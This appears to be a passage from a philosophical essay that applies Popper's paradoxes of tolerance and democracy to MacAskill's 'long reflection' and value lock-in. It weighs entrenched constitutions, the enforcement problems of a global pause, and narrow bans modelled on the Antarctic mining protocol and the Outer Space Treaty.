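But Mill's argument covers only the loss of the power to choose. Lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, also includes events that settle one feature of the future and leave people free in other respects. If a country floods a valley to build a reservoir, later generations will probably never walk there, but they can still call the reservoir a mistake, vote out the party that built it and refuse to flood the next valley. Mill remarked that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some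 limits on their freedom.

Mill's remedy was also very mild. Courts would treat the contract as void, and nobody would have to watch people to stop them from selling themselves. This works because a slave owner needs the law to help him keep his slave, or at least not to interfere. Machines that enforce a constitution by themselves would not need a court's help. To prevent this kind of lock-in, a society would have to stop people from building the machines, which would take inspections and probably a good deal of surveillance.

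### MacAskill's lock-in paradox

In chapter 4 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill accepts that people who want to prevent values from being locked in may have to lock in some institutions and ideas. He calls this the lock-in paradox and compares it to the paradox of tolerance. He writes that liberal societies have to defend themselves against intolerant views "even if doing so requires curtailing the very tolerance they want to preserve" (quoted in Hemerlein, 2023, *Favorite Quotes from “What We Owe The Future” by William MacAskill*).

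A Happier World, a group that made a series of videos about the book, suggests locking in values such as reason, reflection and empathy, and is "happy to live with" the paradox. *What Is Lock-In?*, an essay from the organisation Formation Research, proposes a permanent rule that nobody may ban criticism, so that people could challenge anything else that had become locked in. This rule is easier to defend to people who disagree about values, because a strict traditionalist and a reformer could both use it to criticise each other. The traditionalist would have less reason to accept a permanent commitment to open-minded reflection, which he might blame for the reforms he opposes.

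The philosopher Schliesser (2023) makes a similar objection in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*. MacAskill wants a plurality of values and hopes that open-minded and morally exploratory ones will guide the future. Schliesser replies that accepting deep moral disagreement means tolerating closed-minded and morally cautious views too. He also complains that MacAskill, in writing that "we" should push towards better values, presumes to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Popper's condition supports Schliesser here, because a religious community that will never reconsider its beliefs, but leaves its neighbours and its own dissenters alone, has given nobody a reason to use force against it.

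MacAskill's own suggestions go further than protecting criticism. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several from the same pages of the book. He suggests that lying, bullshitting and brainwashing should be discouraged, and should be especially off limits to people in power. He also suggests that humanity might need international laws against any country becoming too populous, to prevent one culture from conquering the others, much as antitrust law prevents one company from dominating a market.

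The post points out that antitrust law allows monopolies but forbids certain unfair ways of getting one, and some kinds of behaviour by firms that already have one. A company that wins all the customers by making a better product breaks no law. By the same reasoning, the world could forbid a country to grow through conquest or slavery while allowing it to grow through births and immigration.

For Popper, the right to suppress the intolerant also depends on what people do, not on how successful they are. A country that grows because foreigners want to live there has neither refused to argue with anyone nor resorted to violence. MacAskill could reply, as Popper himself argued about economic power, that the strong can sometimes coerce the weak without violence. But Popper's remedy was to build institutions that protect the weak from the strong, not to stop anyone from becoming strong.

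### Orders of tolerance

Godfrey-Smith thinks the paradox of tolerance mostly disappears once we ask what a person is tolerating, an idea he developed with Ben Kerr in a 2019 paper. They begin with choices that interfere with nobody, such as consenting adults' choice of sexual partners. Someone who does not interfere with any of these choices is first-order tolerant. Interfering means coercing or constraining people, for example by hurting them, threatening them or using the law against them. Civil argument does not count as interference.

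Second-order tolerance means not interfering with people who interfere with others. Liberal societies usually combine first-order tolerance with some second-order intolerance. For example, they let adults choose their partners and legally prohibit others from harassing them for it. Popper and Rawls thought a society compromises its tolerance when it restrains the intolerant. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because the society is protecting the choices it meant to leave free. He adds that classifying a policy as first-order or second-order does not justify it, so a society still needs a reason to protect those choices, such as respect for autonomy.

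His scheme seems to fit lock-in well. Suppose the aim is to protect each generation's choice of how to govern itself. A generation that makes its constitution unchangeable interferes with its successors' choices, which is first-order intolerance. A law against such interference is second-order intolerance, and is no more paradoxical than a law against kidnapping.

The difficulty returns if the law is permanent. Godfrey-Smith and Kerr call a combination of policies *behaviourally contradictory* if people interfere with a policy that they follow themselves. Their example is a homophobic person who will not tolerate homophobes. Legislators who ban lock-in permanently come close to this, because they deny their successors any say over the ban in order to stop anyone else from denying those successors a say. They could avoid the contradiction by letting later generations repeal the ban, but then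 a movement that wanted lock-in would only have to win enough votes to repeal it first.

So a smaller version of MacAskill's paradox remains, because we still have to decide how difficult repeal should be. His more recent account of viatopia suggests that repeal should be difficult but possible, since Forethought describes viatopia as stable enough that its structures "cannot be easily overturned".

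Godfrey-Smith also describes how policies of this kind can spread. If higher-order policies exist only to secure goods lower down, they quickly become very intolerant, because protecting those goods requires interfering with nearly everything above them. A government that will do whatever is needed to prevent lock-in might ban the machines that could enforce a permanent constitution, and then the research that might lead to them. It could then put pressure on countries that allow the research, and finally go after people who argue that the policy is too strict. Each measure might reduce the risk, but Popper's condition would rule out the last one, since those people can be answered with argument.

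### Constitutions that nobody may amend

Several democracies have tried to prevent any majority from changing parts of their constitutions. Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, gave the general approach its name in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He saw fascism more as a technique for winning power than as a set of ideas, and thought it succeeded by using democratic rights against democracy. He recommended laws against private armies, political uniforms and subversive parties. Loewenstein was willing to save democracy "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". This formula is more dangerous than Popper's because a government can nearly always find an emergency to justify such violations.

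West Germany adopted a version of militant democracy in its Basic Law of 1949. Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, prohibits amendments that affect the country's division into federal states, the states' participation in lawmaking, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Weimar constitution had no such clause. Under Article 21, the Federal Constitutional Court can also ban parties that seek to abolish the free democratic order. It banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. The judges found that the party wanted to abolish that order but saw no sign that it could succeed. Their reasoning is close to Rawls's requirement that the danger be real.

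The eternity clause, Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, is much weaker than the lock-in that MacAskill fears. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers dispute whether the protected principles would bind that constitution too. The clause also depends on judges, who can change their minds and disagree with each other. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed a body appointed by parliament, instead of the courts, to review secret surveillance. Three judges dissented because they thought the eternity clause prohibited the amendment.

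Future enforcement might leave no such room. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, because there would be no competing states and because AI could help lock it in. If such a constitution contained a mistake, later generations could not wait for a more sympathetic court to correct it.

Legislators do make such mistakes. In March 1861, to try to prevent a civil war, the United States Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have prohibited any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Only a few states ratified it before the war made it irrelevant. Portugal's 1976 constitution, adopted after its revolution, protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment, but politicians amended this provision away in 1989 anyway. Neither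 rule had much to do with keeping mistakes correctable, and the Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery, MacAskill's leading example of an error.

The paradoxes therefore support, at most, entrenching what people need to change everything else, such as free elections and the right to criticise. On this reading, there are good grounds for protecting the democratic principle in the eternity clause and weaker grounds for protecting the division into federal states, although dispersing power makes it harder for anyone to seize all of it.

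The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron would object even to this narrower kind of entrenchment. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that citizens reasonably disagree about what rights people have and what democracy requires, such as whether prisoners should vote or whether a rich candidate may spend unlimited money on a campaign. In his view, someone who prevents later majorities from changing an answer shows "self-assurance and mistrust", because they are confident in their own view and suspicious of everyone who may come to hold another.

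Supporters of entrenchment often compare a constitution to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. He knew that the Sirens' song would make him irrational, so he told his crew in advance to ignore his later orders. Waldron instead imagines a woman who has long been torn between religious views. She settles on one, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the keys, with instructions never to return them. Later her doubts revive and she asks for the keys. Unlike Ulysses, she is still reasoning, so a friend who refuses is taking sides in her argument with herself. Much the same could be true of a later generation that wants to change an entrenched clause, and anyone who believes in moral progress should expect this to happen quite often.

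The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He points out that rules give people powers as well as taking them away. A nation cannot decide anything by vote until it has rules about who votes and how to count. A generation can also protect the choices of later generations by limiting what its immediate successors may do. In Holmes's image, a constitution lets one generation help its grandchildren avoid being sold into slavery by its children. This is almost exactly the argument for forbidding lock-in. It extends Mill's example of the slave contract to one generation signing on behalf of the next.

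Jon Elster made the comparison with Ulysses famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he mostly withdrew it for constitutions, arguing that constitution-makers usually want to bind other people, not themselves. Holmes's argument about grandchildren survives this objection because it doesn't assume that the people who make a constitution are the same people it binds.

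Waldron can also accept that voting needs rules without accepting that the rules must be unchangeable. New Zealand's arrangement may suit both sides. Its parliament can change certain basic voting rules, such as the voting age, only with the support of 75% of its members or a majority in a referendum. But the requirement doesn't cover the section that imposes it, so an ordinary majority in parliament could legally repeal that section. The protection therefore depends on politicians continuing to respect it, which would provide little security if a single lapse could be permanent.

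### How much the paradoxes allow

The strength of the argument varies with the kind of lock-in. A dictator who replaced the police with loyal machines would be the bully in Popper's paradox of freedom, and all of Popper's reasons for resistance would apply. If voters peacefully approved a treaty that machines would enforce for ever, nobody would have used fists or pistols, but the paradox of democracy would still be a reason to reject it, because the public would permanently lose its control over the government.

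Settlers who leave for other stars are a harder case for the defenders. Their departure might end any chance of worldwide coordination, but they could leave without forcing anything on anyone, and each settlement could go on correcting its own mistakes. The defenders would need another argument to show that the settlers threaten freedom, perhaps one about future wars between settlements or about how the first arrivals would divide up space.

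Lock-in can also happen without any act that a law could forbid. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates takeover by a central power with the gradual settling of values through decentralised competition. A law can prohibit a takeover, but to prevent the gradual process, a government would have to interfere with trade, migration and persuasion wherever they were making people's values more alike. It would then be suppressing opinions because they were winning the argument, which is the opposite of what Popper intended.

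Popper's paradoxes justify a narrow ban on acts that would destroy people's ability to correct their rulers and institutions. They are not enough to justify a general pause, which would stop the settlers as well as the dictator. The defenders' arguments about option value may justify asking people to postpone other irreversible steps, but an expected benefit from waiting is a much weaker reason for using force than a threat to everyone's freedom.

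Even a narrow ban has a problem with timing. Popper wanted to hold force back until argument and public opinion had failed, but by the time they had visibly failed against a regime with loyal machines, it might be too late to use force. One solution is to prohibit visible preparations. Britain's Public Order Act of 1936 banned quasi-military political organisations without waiting for one to attempt a coup. A law against building enforcement machines that nobody can switch off would work similarly. The case for such a law weakens the further it extends from the machines into general research, because much of that research will have harmless uses and the danger will be harder to demonstrate.

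Somebody would have to judge how near the danger was. The philosopher Brennan, in *Liberal Tolerance for an Intolerant Age*, warns that nobody, least of all someone with power, can be relied on to restrain only those who deserve it, at the right moment and without excessive force. Popper's answer to the paradoxes assumed a government that the public could control. In Germany, voters can remove the government, and the judges who decide whether to ban a party serve limited terms. But a ban on lock-in would have to cover the whole world, and there is not yet a world public that could vote out the people enforcing it.

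## The critics' case: a coordinated pause concentrates authority

The long reflection, as MacAskill first described it, would postpone far more than the building of machines that nobody can switch off. A law against such machines would restrict a few governments and companies, but in 2021 the economist Robin Hanson argued that only a world government could enforce the long reflection. Other critics have added that such a government would settle, without anyone's consent, many of the questions the reflection ought to leave open.

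### How small choices become irreversible

Hanson starts from the premise that large social changes usually result from many small choices. These choices are correlated because what some people do affects what others do, expect and want. Within a few decades, they can add up to a change so broad and deep that reversing it would be extremely difficult, even if it were possible in principle.

The spread of the car is an example. Families bought cars one at a time. Shops moved to the edge of town, where there was room to park, and buses ran less often as they lost passengers, so more families needed cars. A government could in principle move the shops and houses back, but only by rebuilding much of the country.

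No single purchase in this story was irreversible, so an authority that wanted to prevent the outcome would have to predict which ordinary choices were going to add up to it and restrict them early. Hanson says that doing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few exceptional disasters, such as nuclear war or pandemics, and that such coordination would deserve the name "world government". He also thinks people might get so used to a static world that the pause would never end. He accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas, for a limited time, before an especially important decision.

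In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reach a similar conclusion by considering economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. They argue that to spend those 200 years preparing for change on that scale, people would first have to block it, which would mean blocking even modest growth. The problem is worse for longer versions of the reflection, because even at 0.1% a year, output would multiply by about 22,000 over 10,000 years.

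Growth alone does not lock anything in, and a society could grow richer by curing diseases and writing better music. But discoveries are irreversible, and MacAskill wanted empirical knowledge to keep improving during the reflection. So even he did not propose to stop every irreversible change, and the dispute is partly about which ones he would stop.

When a summary of Hanson's argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, some commenters thought he had misread the proposal. One suggested that a long reflection could allow many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as truth-seeking people controlled its long-term direction and it firmly ruled out changes that are irreversible even in principle. Someone replied that reversibility depends on effort and coordination, and that with enough effort, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible.

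The reply goes a little too far. Nobody can revive a language whose last speakers died without leaving records, or catch a spacecraft that left long ago at nearly the speed of light. But the commenter's strict definition leaves out much of what the defenders fear. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill notes that people in power may keep society a certain way indefinitely even though they could change it at any time, and he regards such cases as central to lock-in. A dictatorship of this kind is reversible in principle, because the dictator could resign, so the strict definition excludes it.

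The defenders therefore need a definition that includes the dictator but excludes the car. They could say that the dictator destroys people's ability to correct their rulers and the car does not. That distinction is sensible, but it would justify forbidding dictatorship, not postponing irreversible change in general.

Another commenter pointed out that human societies changed very slowly for most of history and that many people dislike change, so a static society might suit us better than Hanson supposes. But most of those societies did not know how to do what a paused society would have to forbid. A third commenter, using ageing as an example, questioned whether governments could pay for research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that would let people live past 120.

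Habit and taboo might partly replace policing, since a population that found change unthinkable would need little supervision, but it would resemble what Popper called a closed society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accused Plato of wanting to arrest all political and social change and of turning philosophy into an enforcer of authority. Popper thought Plato had partly modelled his ideal state on Sparta, which censored its citizens and strictly limited their contact with foreigners. People raised in such a society would probably keep the pause, but they would be badly prepared for the purpose of the long reflection, which is to question their own values.

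### Ord's bare minimum

Ord is wary of world government in *The Precipice*. He says some early thinkers on existential risk believed humanity would need one, but he fears that a politically uniform world with a single point of control could increase the overall danger, either through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity could better achieve existential security with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints", just enough to stop people in one or two countries from putting everyone's future at risk. The options he lists range from improving minor agencies to reforming the UN Security Council or creating new institutions.

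Ord also expects people to be able to amend whatever they set up. In a passage that *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war* quotes, he compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity, and says a constitution should include a way to adjust its own rules when circumstances change unexpectedly.

Popper thought that institutions could prevent aggression between states, so he probably would not have objected in principle to an international authority enforcing a pause. In his 1948 essay *Utopia and Violence*, he was equally hopeful that an international court and police force could protect ill-treated minorities. But victims of aggression and persecution can complain to a court, whereas the victims of settling space too early and in the wrong way may not be born for a million years.

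Ord's reply also deals mainly with existential security, the first of his three phases, whereas Hanson's argument concerns the second. The power needed to prevent a catastrophe may differ from the power needed to postpone all large irreversible choices, because it depends on how many people can take the forbidden step. Only a few governments can build nuclear weapons, and inspectors know what the factories look like. But Ord's examples of bold steps that call for prior reflection include genetically improving human biology and allowing people to adopt many different new biological forms. Parents and doctors would take these steps, perhaps in thousands of clinics, and a couple refused in one country could travel to another. The minimum constraint needed to postpone these steps might have to bind every clinic in the world, which would still be a lot of power.

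### Security first, reflection afterwards

Ord's three phases assume that humanity can make itself safe first and take its largest decisions later. In his 2020 essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that this sequence is possible. He takes nuclear war as his example because people understand the technology fairly well and the real danger is political. He thinks eliminating that danger would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear power. But whether to create such structures is exactly the kind of decision that Ord's plan would postpone until people have reflected.

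MacAskill's hope for the reflection raises the same difficulty. He imagined that some participants might have enhanced their own intelligence, but whether humans should do so is one of the main questions they would have to consider. Stocker adds that people might keep up the effort for 10,000 years only if they lived to see the end of it, and then they would also have to decide in advance whether humans should live that long. He compares the participants to people today who look back on the Industrial Revolution and regret the environmental damage. We may be able to repair the environment, but he doubts that our descendants could undo human enhancement or certain political reforms.

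A defender can accept that some large choices must come before the long reflection, since reflection would still help with the choices that remain. Political choices differ in how easily people can revisit them. If several nuclear powers agree by treaty to dismantle their weapons under inspection, a later generation can renegotiate the treaty, but if one state disarms all the others, any later change needs that state's agreement. Stocker's objection therefore leaves Ord with a reason to prefer amendable treaties to a hegemon, although treaties that governments can leave will provide less security.

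Stocker also expects somebody to break the pause. MacAskill's essay on path-dependence suggests why the temptation would be strong. He estimates that it would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output to send small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. Stocker argues that the more likely someone is to defect, the less everyone else gains by waiting, and that if defection were known to be selfishly rational, everyone would know that the reflection could not finish.

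A pause seems to have some chance of holding, since some groups might value the reflection more than what they would gain by launching, and others might be able to verify that their rivals were keeping a promise. But it would have to hold every group capable of a launch for thousands of years. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent people from following their own interests for so long, and that creating them would again decide something the reflection was meant to examine.

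### Could anybody remove the enforcers?

If the world's governments agreed to a broad pause and created a commission to enforce it, Popper would want to know what people could do about commissioners who turned out to be foolish or corrupt.

The commissioners would have to say which acts were irreversible. A province seceding, a company selling a drug that slows ageing, or a new religion converting millions of people could each change the future permanently, so the commissioners could find grounds for stopping whichever they disliked. Withholding permission also has permanent effects, since patients may die while the commission deliberates.

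Popper recommends two rules from the law courts for forming opinions in general: hear both sides, and remember that a party to a case is a poor judge of it. The commissioners would break the second rule if they had to decide whether abolishing their own commission would be irreversible. An independent court could hear such cases, as constitutional courts do within countries, but the world would then have to agree on who appointed the judges.

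A pause would make it harder for elections to keep the commissioners in check. Goldstein and Salib, who cite Popper on this point, argue that democracies can correct errors even if voters know little about policy, because voters only need to notice that things are going badly and throw the government out. But the main losses from a pause would be hard to notice, because they would be discoveries that nobody made and places where nobody settled. A paused society would also lose much of the practical feedback that people get from trying out new ways of living.

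The losers of an election accept the result partly because they expect to win a later one, and because no policy is final. It would be risky to treat the pause as provisional in this way, since a single term of office without it might be long enough for someone to launch the spacecraft. A pause of 10,000 years, with an election every five years, would have to survive 2,000 elections. If its supporters had a 99.9% chance of winning each one, independently of the others, their chance of winning them all would be

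0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

For a 90% chance of winning them all, their risk of defeat in each election could be no higher than about one in 19,000. Real elections are not independent, and several rival parties might support the pause, so voters could change their rulers without ending it. But no democracy can guarantee such agreement for 10,000 years. Commissioners who believed the whole future depended on the pause would have a strong motive to make sure its opponents never won, and if they succeeded, they would be running what Popper called a tyranny.

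A short pause would be much easier to combine with free elections. A 200-year pause would include only 40 elections, and supporters with the same 99.9% chance of winning each one would have a 96% chance of winning them all. If they lost, the voters might be right, since people who live under a policy often notice faults its designers missed.

### Nobody outside to compare with

People who cannot remove a government can sometimes still see that others live better. East Germans could watch West German television, and the comparison embarrassed their rulers for decades. In a post published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan explains how such comparisons weaken totalitarian states. To last, a totalitarian regime has to find reliable successors, but as long as free countries exist, it must expose potential successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its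 rivals. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a regime that ruled everyone would have no rivals to keep up with.

MacAskill agrees with much of this. In an essay for Forethought, he lists global concentration of power among the causes of lock-in and notes that any worldwide institution, even a democratic one, might last longer because it would have no outside competition. He also expects people who seek to rule the world to be sadistic or psychopathic more often than average. Critics can still ask how he would enforce a broad pause without creating the danger he describes.

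MacAskill's own view of competition is not entirely settled. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser (2022) observes that MacAskill criticises world government partly because military rivalry encourages invention. Two chapters earlier, MacAskill had warned that a war between great powers might lead to human extinction. Rival states expose a government's mistakes, but they may also start a war that destroys it and everyone else.

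*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum post critical of global surveillance, argues for relying more on competition and letting individuals decide how to steer technology, because other people's different decisions hedge against any one person's mistakes. Governments often do the wrong thing even when experts have known better for a long time. For example, economists have long considered farm subsidies wasteful, but almost every country has them because they benefit a small and politically active group. A commission might ignore the conclusions of the long reflection for similar reasons.

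But making different decisions doesn't protect against a mistake that kills everyone. One commenter on the post replied that unusually strong surveillance and enforcement might be justified for particular types of activity during a dangerous period, without becoming general or permanent. This is a good argument for measures against engineered pandemics, but a much weaker one for the broad pause, because the pause would apply to many activities that endanger nobody's life.

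Goldstein and Salib note that the argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that AI could make values permanent depends on a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. Regular elections, separated powers and individual rights all make such an institution less likely to emerge. An enforcer strong enough to hold every great power to a pause would come close to having that dominance. People who set up the enforcer to prevent lock-in might therefore create the institution that lock-in requires.

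Several great powers could instead police each other. Each would have a reason to expose the others' cheating, which would preserve some outside criticism. But the great powers would also share an interest in preventing anyone else from catching up, and the citizens of a small country could not vote any of them out.

### Consent and conscience

Even an enforcer that people could remove would need some right to give orders. Schliesser accuses MacAskill of legislating for humanity without its consent, and says that *What We Owe the Future* never explains where longtermists would get the authority.

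This complaint is rather harsh when aimed at MacAskill's book. Publishing an argument does not force anybody to act on it, and Schliesser acknowledges in a later post that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. MacAskill also recognises that people may be suspicious, so he wants any effort to remove the risk of lock-in to be transparent and to reassure everyone. The complaint is much stronger against an enforced pause, because the enforcers would be making people wait.

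A defender could answer that nobody will have consented to the alternative either, since settlers who divide up the galaxy will be deciding for billions of people not yet born. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral. But it doesn't give the enforcers a right to rule, just as seeing a neighbour about to make a terrible decision doesn't give a bystander the right to run the neighbour's household.

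Schliesser's second objection, about conscience, draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas argued that people's most basic interest is in not having to take part in ends they find repugnant, and that this matters more than being able to choose their own ends. Schliesser claims only that acting against one's conscience is very bad, not that it is the worst fate. He finds it odd that MacAskill's book apparently never uses the word "conscience", since its main example of someone who changed moral opinion is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who appealed to conscience in his campaign against slavery.

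The long reflection could put many people in the position Kukathas describes. A doctor who believes she must save any life she can might have to withhold a treatment for ageing. A religious community might believe that God has commanded it to fill the heavens with life. MacAskill would welcome both into the debate, but under a broad pause they would have to obey the other side's answer while the debate continued. Schliesser expects people in this position to become indignant and resist, and their resistance would give the enforcers a reason to ask for more power.

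Conscience cannot settle the matter alone, because it can support opposite conclusions. Lay refused to own slaves and wanted everyone else to stop too, and the law eventually forced them to. But slavery has identifiable victims, whereas the doctor's patients would suffer to protect people from something nobody had yet shown to be an error.

### Waiting for a distant answer

Popper warns that ideals change while utopian planners are still at work. In *Utopia and Violence* he adds that the planners have to suppress competing aims to keep everyone moving in the same direction, and eventually have to suppress the memory of those aims as far as possible.

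Proponents of the long reflection have no blueprint to impose, so much of this criticism doesn't apply to them. But a very long pause would also need what Popper calls "constancy of aim", because hundreds of generations would have to share the aim of waiting. Stocker counts about 500 generations in 10,000 years and asks how anyone could expect them to give up their own interests for people further away in time than the pyramid builders are from us. If they refused, someone would have to force them to continue the pause.

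Masrani (2020) uses Popper's essay against strong longtermism, the view that the very distant future should dominate our moral decisions. He quotes Popper's rule that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations" and adds that no individual is more of an expert in morality than another. If he is right about expertise, a panel of philosophers would have no special claim to decide when humanity had reflected for long enough. Even if he is wrong, expertise alone would not give the panel that claim, just as a dietitian's knowledge of food does not entitle her to control what her patients eat.

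Masrani was criticizing a paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill about how to set priorities, especially in charitable giving. The paper did not propose a pause, and it counted a totalitarian world government with AI-controlled police among the disasters worth paying to prevent. Greaves and MacAskill clearly did not want to rule anybody. Masrani's argument applies to the long reflection only to the extent that somebody has to force living people to wait, which depends heavily on the version of the long reflection.

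### Which long reflection the critics hit

The version of the long reflection that MacAskill sketched in 2018 is the most vulnerable to this criticism. Hanson's argument about small choices is a good objection to a pause that broad, and nobody has described an enforcer that would keep passing Popper's test for 10,000 years. MacAskill's later essays put much more emphasis on keeping power dispersed.

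Most of Hanson's argument does not apply to Ord's version, because Ord would hold back only bold and possibly irreversible steps, not ordinary life. Stocker's doubts about the order of events still apply to the institutions that would make humanity secure. Someone would also have to decide which steps count as bold, and deciding this for steps that individuals could take in a clinic would give that person considerable power over private life.

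Goldstein and Salib consider a version of the long reflection that needs no enforcer. They suggest that liberal societies have been reflecting on their values for centuries through democratic debate and market choices, and they ask what new process proponents are offering. Proponents could offer better institutions for debate or more money for moral philosophy, neither of which would have worried Popper. But a voluntary reflection would not stop anyone who preferred to go ahead.

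They also discuss handing the work to an AI system that could do millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Nobody would have to police a long wait, but people would still have to decide what to do with the answer. If they had to obey it, the AI system would become an authority they could not argue with on equal terms, and if it had to defend its conclusions in public like everyone else, it might fail to persuade them. Stocker thinks a similar shortcut would avoid some of the racing and politics, but he points out that people could make a disastrous and irreversible choice while building the computer.

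## The middle position: banning specific irreversible acts

Governments could forbid or delay a few specific irreversible acts and leave everything else alone. This is a middle position between a voluntary reflection, which would stop nobody, and a worldwide pause, which would need enforcers nobody could safely trust.

Even Hanson leaves some room for this. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he rejects "wholesale prevention of practically irreversible change" but allows that people could perhaps hold back change "in a few limited areas for limited times", which would give them longer to think about especially important actions. He does not say which areas. But his main objection to a broad pause was that it would have to control millions of small choices, which a ban on a few acts would not have to do.

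The critic who compared MacAskill's population limits with antitrust law also thinks avoiding moral mistakes is worth a lot of effort. He wants that effort to go on alongside economic growth and the settlement of space, partly because he expects people to reason worse once they no longer have to solve practical problems. Ord, who defends the long reflection, already wanted as few binding international constraints as possible.

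The two sides would still disagree about what to forbid. MacAskill would probably put settling other stars near the top of the list, and this critic would leave it off.

### How a ban differs from a pause

Suppose a country forbids the demolition of its medieval churches. Builders can look up whether a building is on the register. Inspectors have to monitor only the churches, and the cost falls mainly on the owners. If parliament decides that one church is not worth keeping, it can take that church off the register and still protect the rest.

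Now suppose the country forbids anything that would permanently change the character of its towns. Nobody can say in advance whether a new supermarket would break the law, so officials have to judge every application and watch every street. Everyone who wants to build, move or open a shop bears some of the burden. The law is also harder to repeal, because parliament must either lift all of it at once or let officials grant exceptions, which gives the officials more power.

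A narrow ban can be unfair, since a majority may readily impose a burden that only a few people will bear. But those few will know what they have lost, and they will have a strong reason to complain and to look for flaws in the argument for the ban. Popper relied on such complaints to reveal mistakes. A general pause would spread its losses across so many people that hardly anyone would have a strong reason to investigate them.

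The amount of monitoring a ban needs also depends on how many violations it would take to defeat the ban's purpose. If one owner illegally knocks down a church, the other churches are still standing. But some acts would do their damage the first time anyone carried them out, so to prevent them a government would have to catch every offender beforehand.

### Antarctica and outer space

In 1988 the countries that jointly manage Antarctica adopted a convention that would have allowed some regulated mining. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes how Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, refused to sign the convention in May 1989 and won the support of France. By October 1991 the same countries had agreed to ban mining altogether.

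Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) consists of one sentence: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." This allows geologists to drill for samples but bars companies from drilling for oil. The countries with a vote on Antarctic affairs, called consultative parties, can send observers to inspect each other's stations, ships and records, and the inspection reports become public.

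The ban on Antarctic mining has no time limit, though many people believe it expires after 50 years. Until 2048, the consultative parties can lift it only by unanimous agreement. From January 2048, any one of them can call for a review conference. A majority of all the parties can then adopt a change, if that majority includes three-quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991. The change takes effect once three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including every member of the 1991 group. To remove the ban, they must also have a binding system for deciding whether to allow mining, and on what conditions.

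These terms give each of the 1991 countries a veto. Hanson worried that a small group could similarly keep the long reflection going for ever if ending it required a strong consensus. The Protocol does let countries leave. If an amendment has not come into force three years after its adoption, any party may give notice and leave two years later. One country could therefore block a change adopted in 2048, but the others could be out by 2053. This exit clause works reasonably well for mining, since a country that left and opened a mine would do only limited damage to everyone else. It would be dangerous in a ban on something that one country could inflict on the whole world.

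The Protocol also delays some acts without forbidding them. A country that plans something with more than a minor or transitory impact must publish a draft assessment, allow 90 days for comments and give the other parties a chance to discuss it. This can delay the decision by no more than 15 months. Governments could use the same procedure for other irreversible acts. It gives critics time to find mistakes, and because the delay is limited, officials do not have to judge whether everybody has thought for long enough.

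The Antarctic mining ban has not yet been tested against people with a great deal to gain from mining, so its survival so far is weak evidence that a ban would hold against them. Antarctica has no permanent population, ice covers nearly all of its rock, and no company had a profitable mine there to give up.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. The treaty allows free exploration and scientific research. A claim of sovereignty is easy to detect, since a country that kept its claim secret would gain nothing. But lawyers disagree about whether Article II is compatible with a 2015 United States law that gives American companies ownership of whatever they mine from asteroids.

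The treaty's ban on claiming territory would not be enough to protect the long reflection. Settlers could occupy a distant star system without claiming it, and if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects, they could keep it without legal title. Any country can also withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. To prevent lock-in, a ban would have to cover a physical act, such as launching a spacecraft that can build settlements and copies of itself around other stars. Such a ban would still let people go anywhere in the solar system.

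Such a ban might be easy to monitor at first. The sun's output in one minute is roughly 40 million times the energy humanity now uses in a year, and MacAskill thinks reaching the whole galaxy would take even more, so nobody could hide the equipment. But a launch to one nearby star would need vastly less energy, and nobody could call the spacecraft back once it was far enough away.

### Edited embryos and mirror bacteria

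There are far more parents and doctors than governments with space programmes, so limits on heritable genome editing are harder to enforce. If a doctor edits an embryo's DNA, the child may pass the change on to later generations. About thirty countries have ratified the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention (1997). Article 13 permits changes to a patient's genome for medical reasons, but not if the aim is to change the genomes of descendants.

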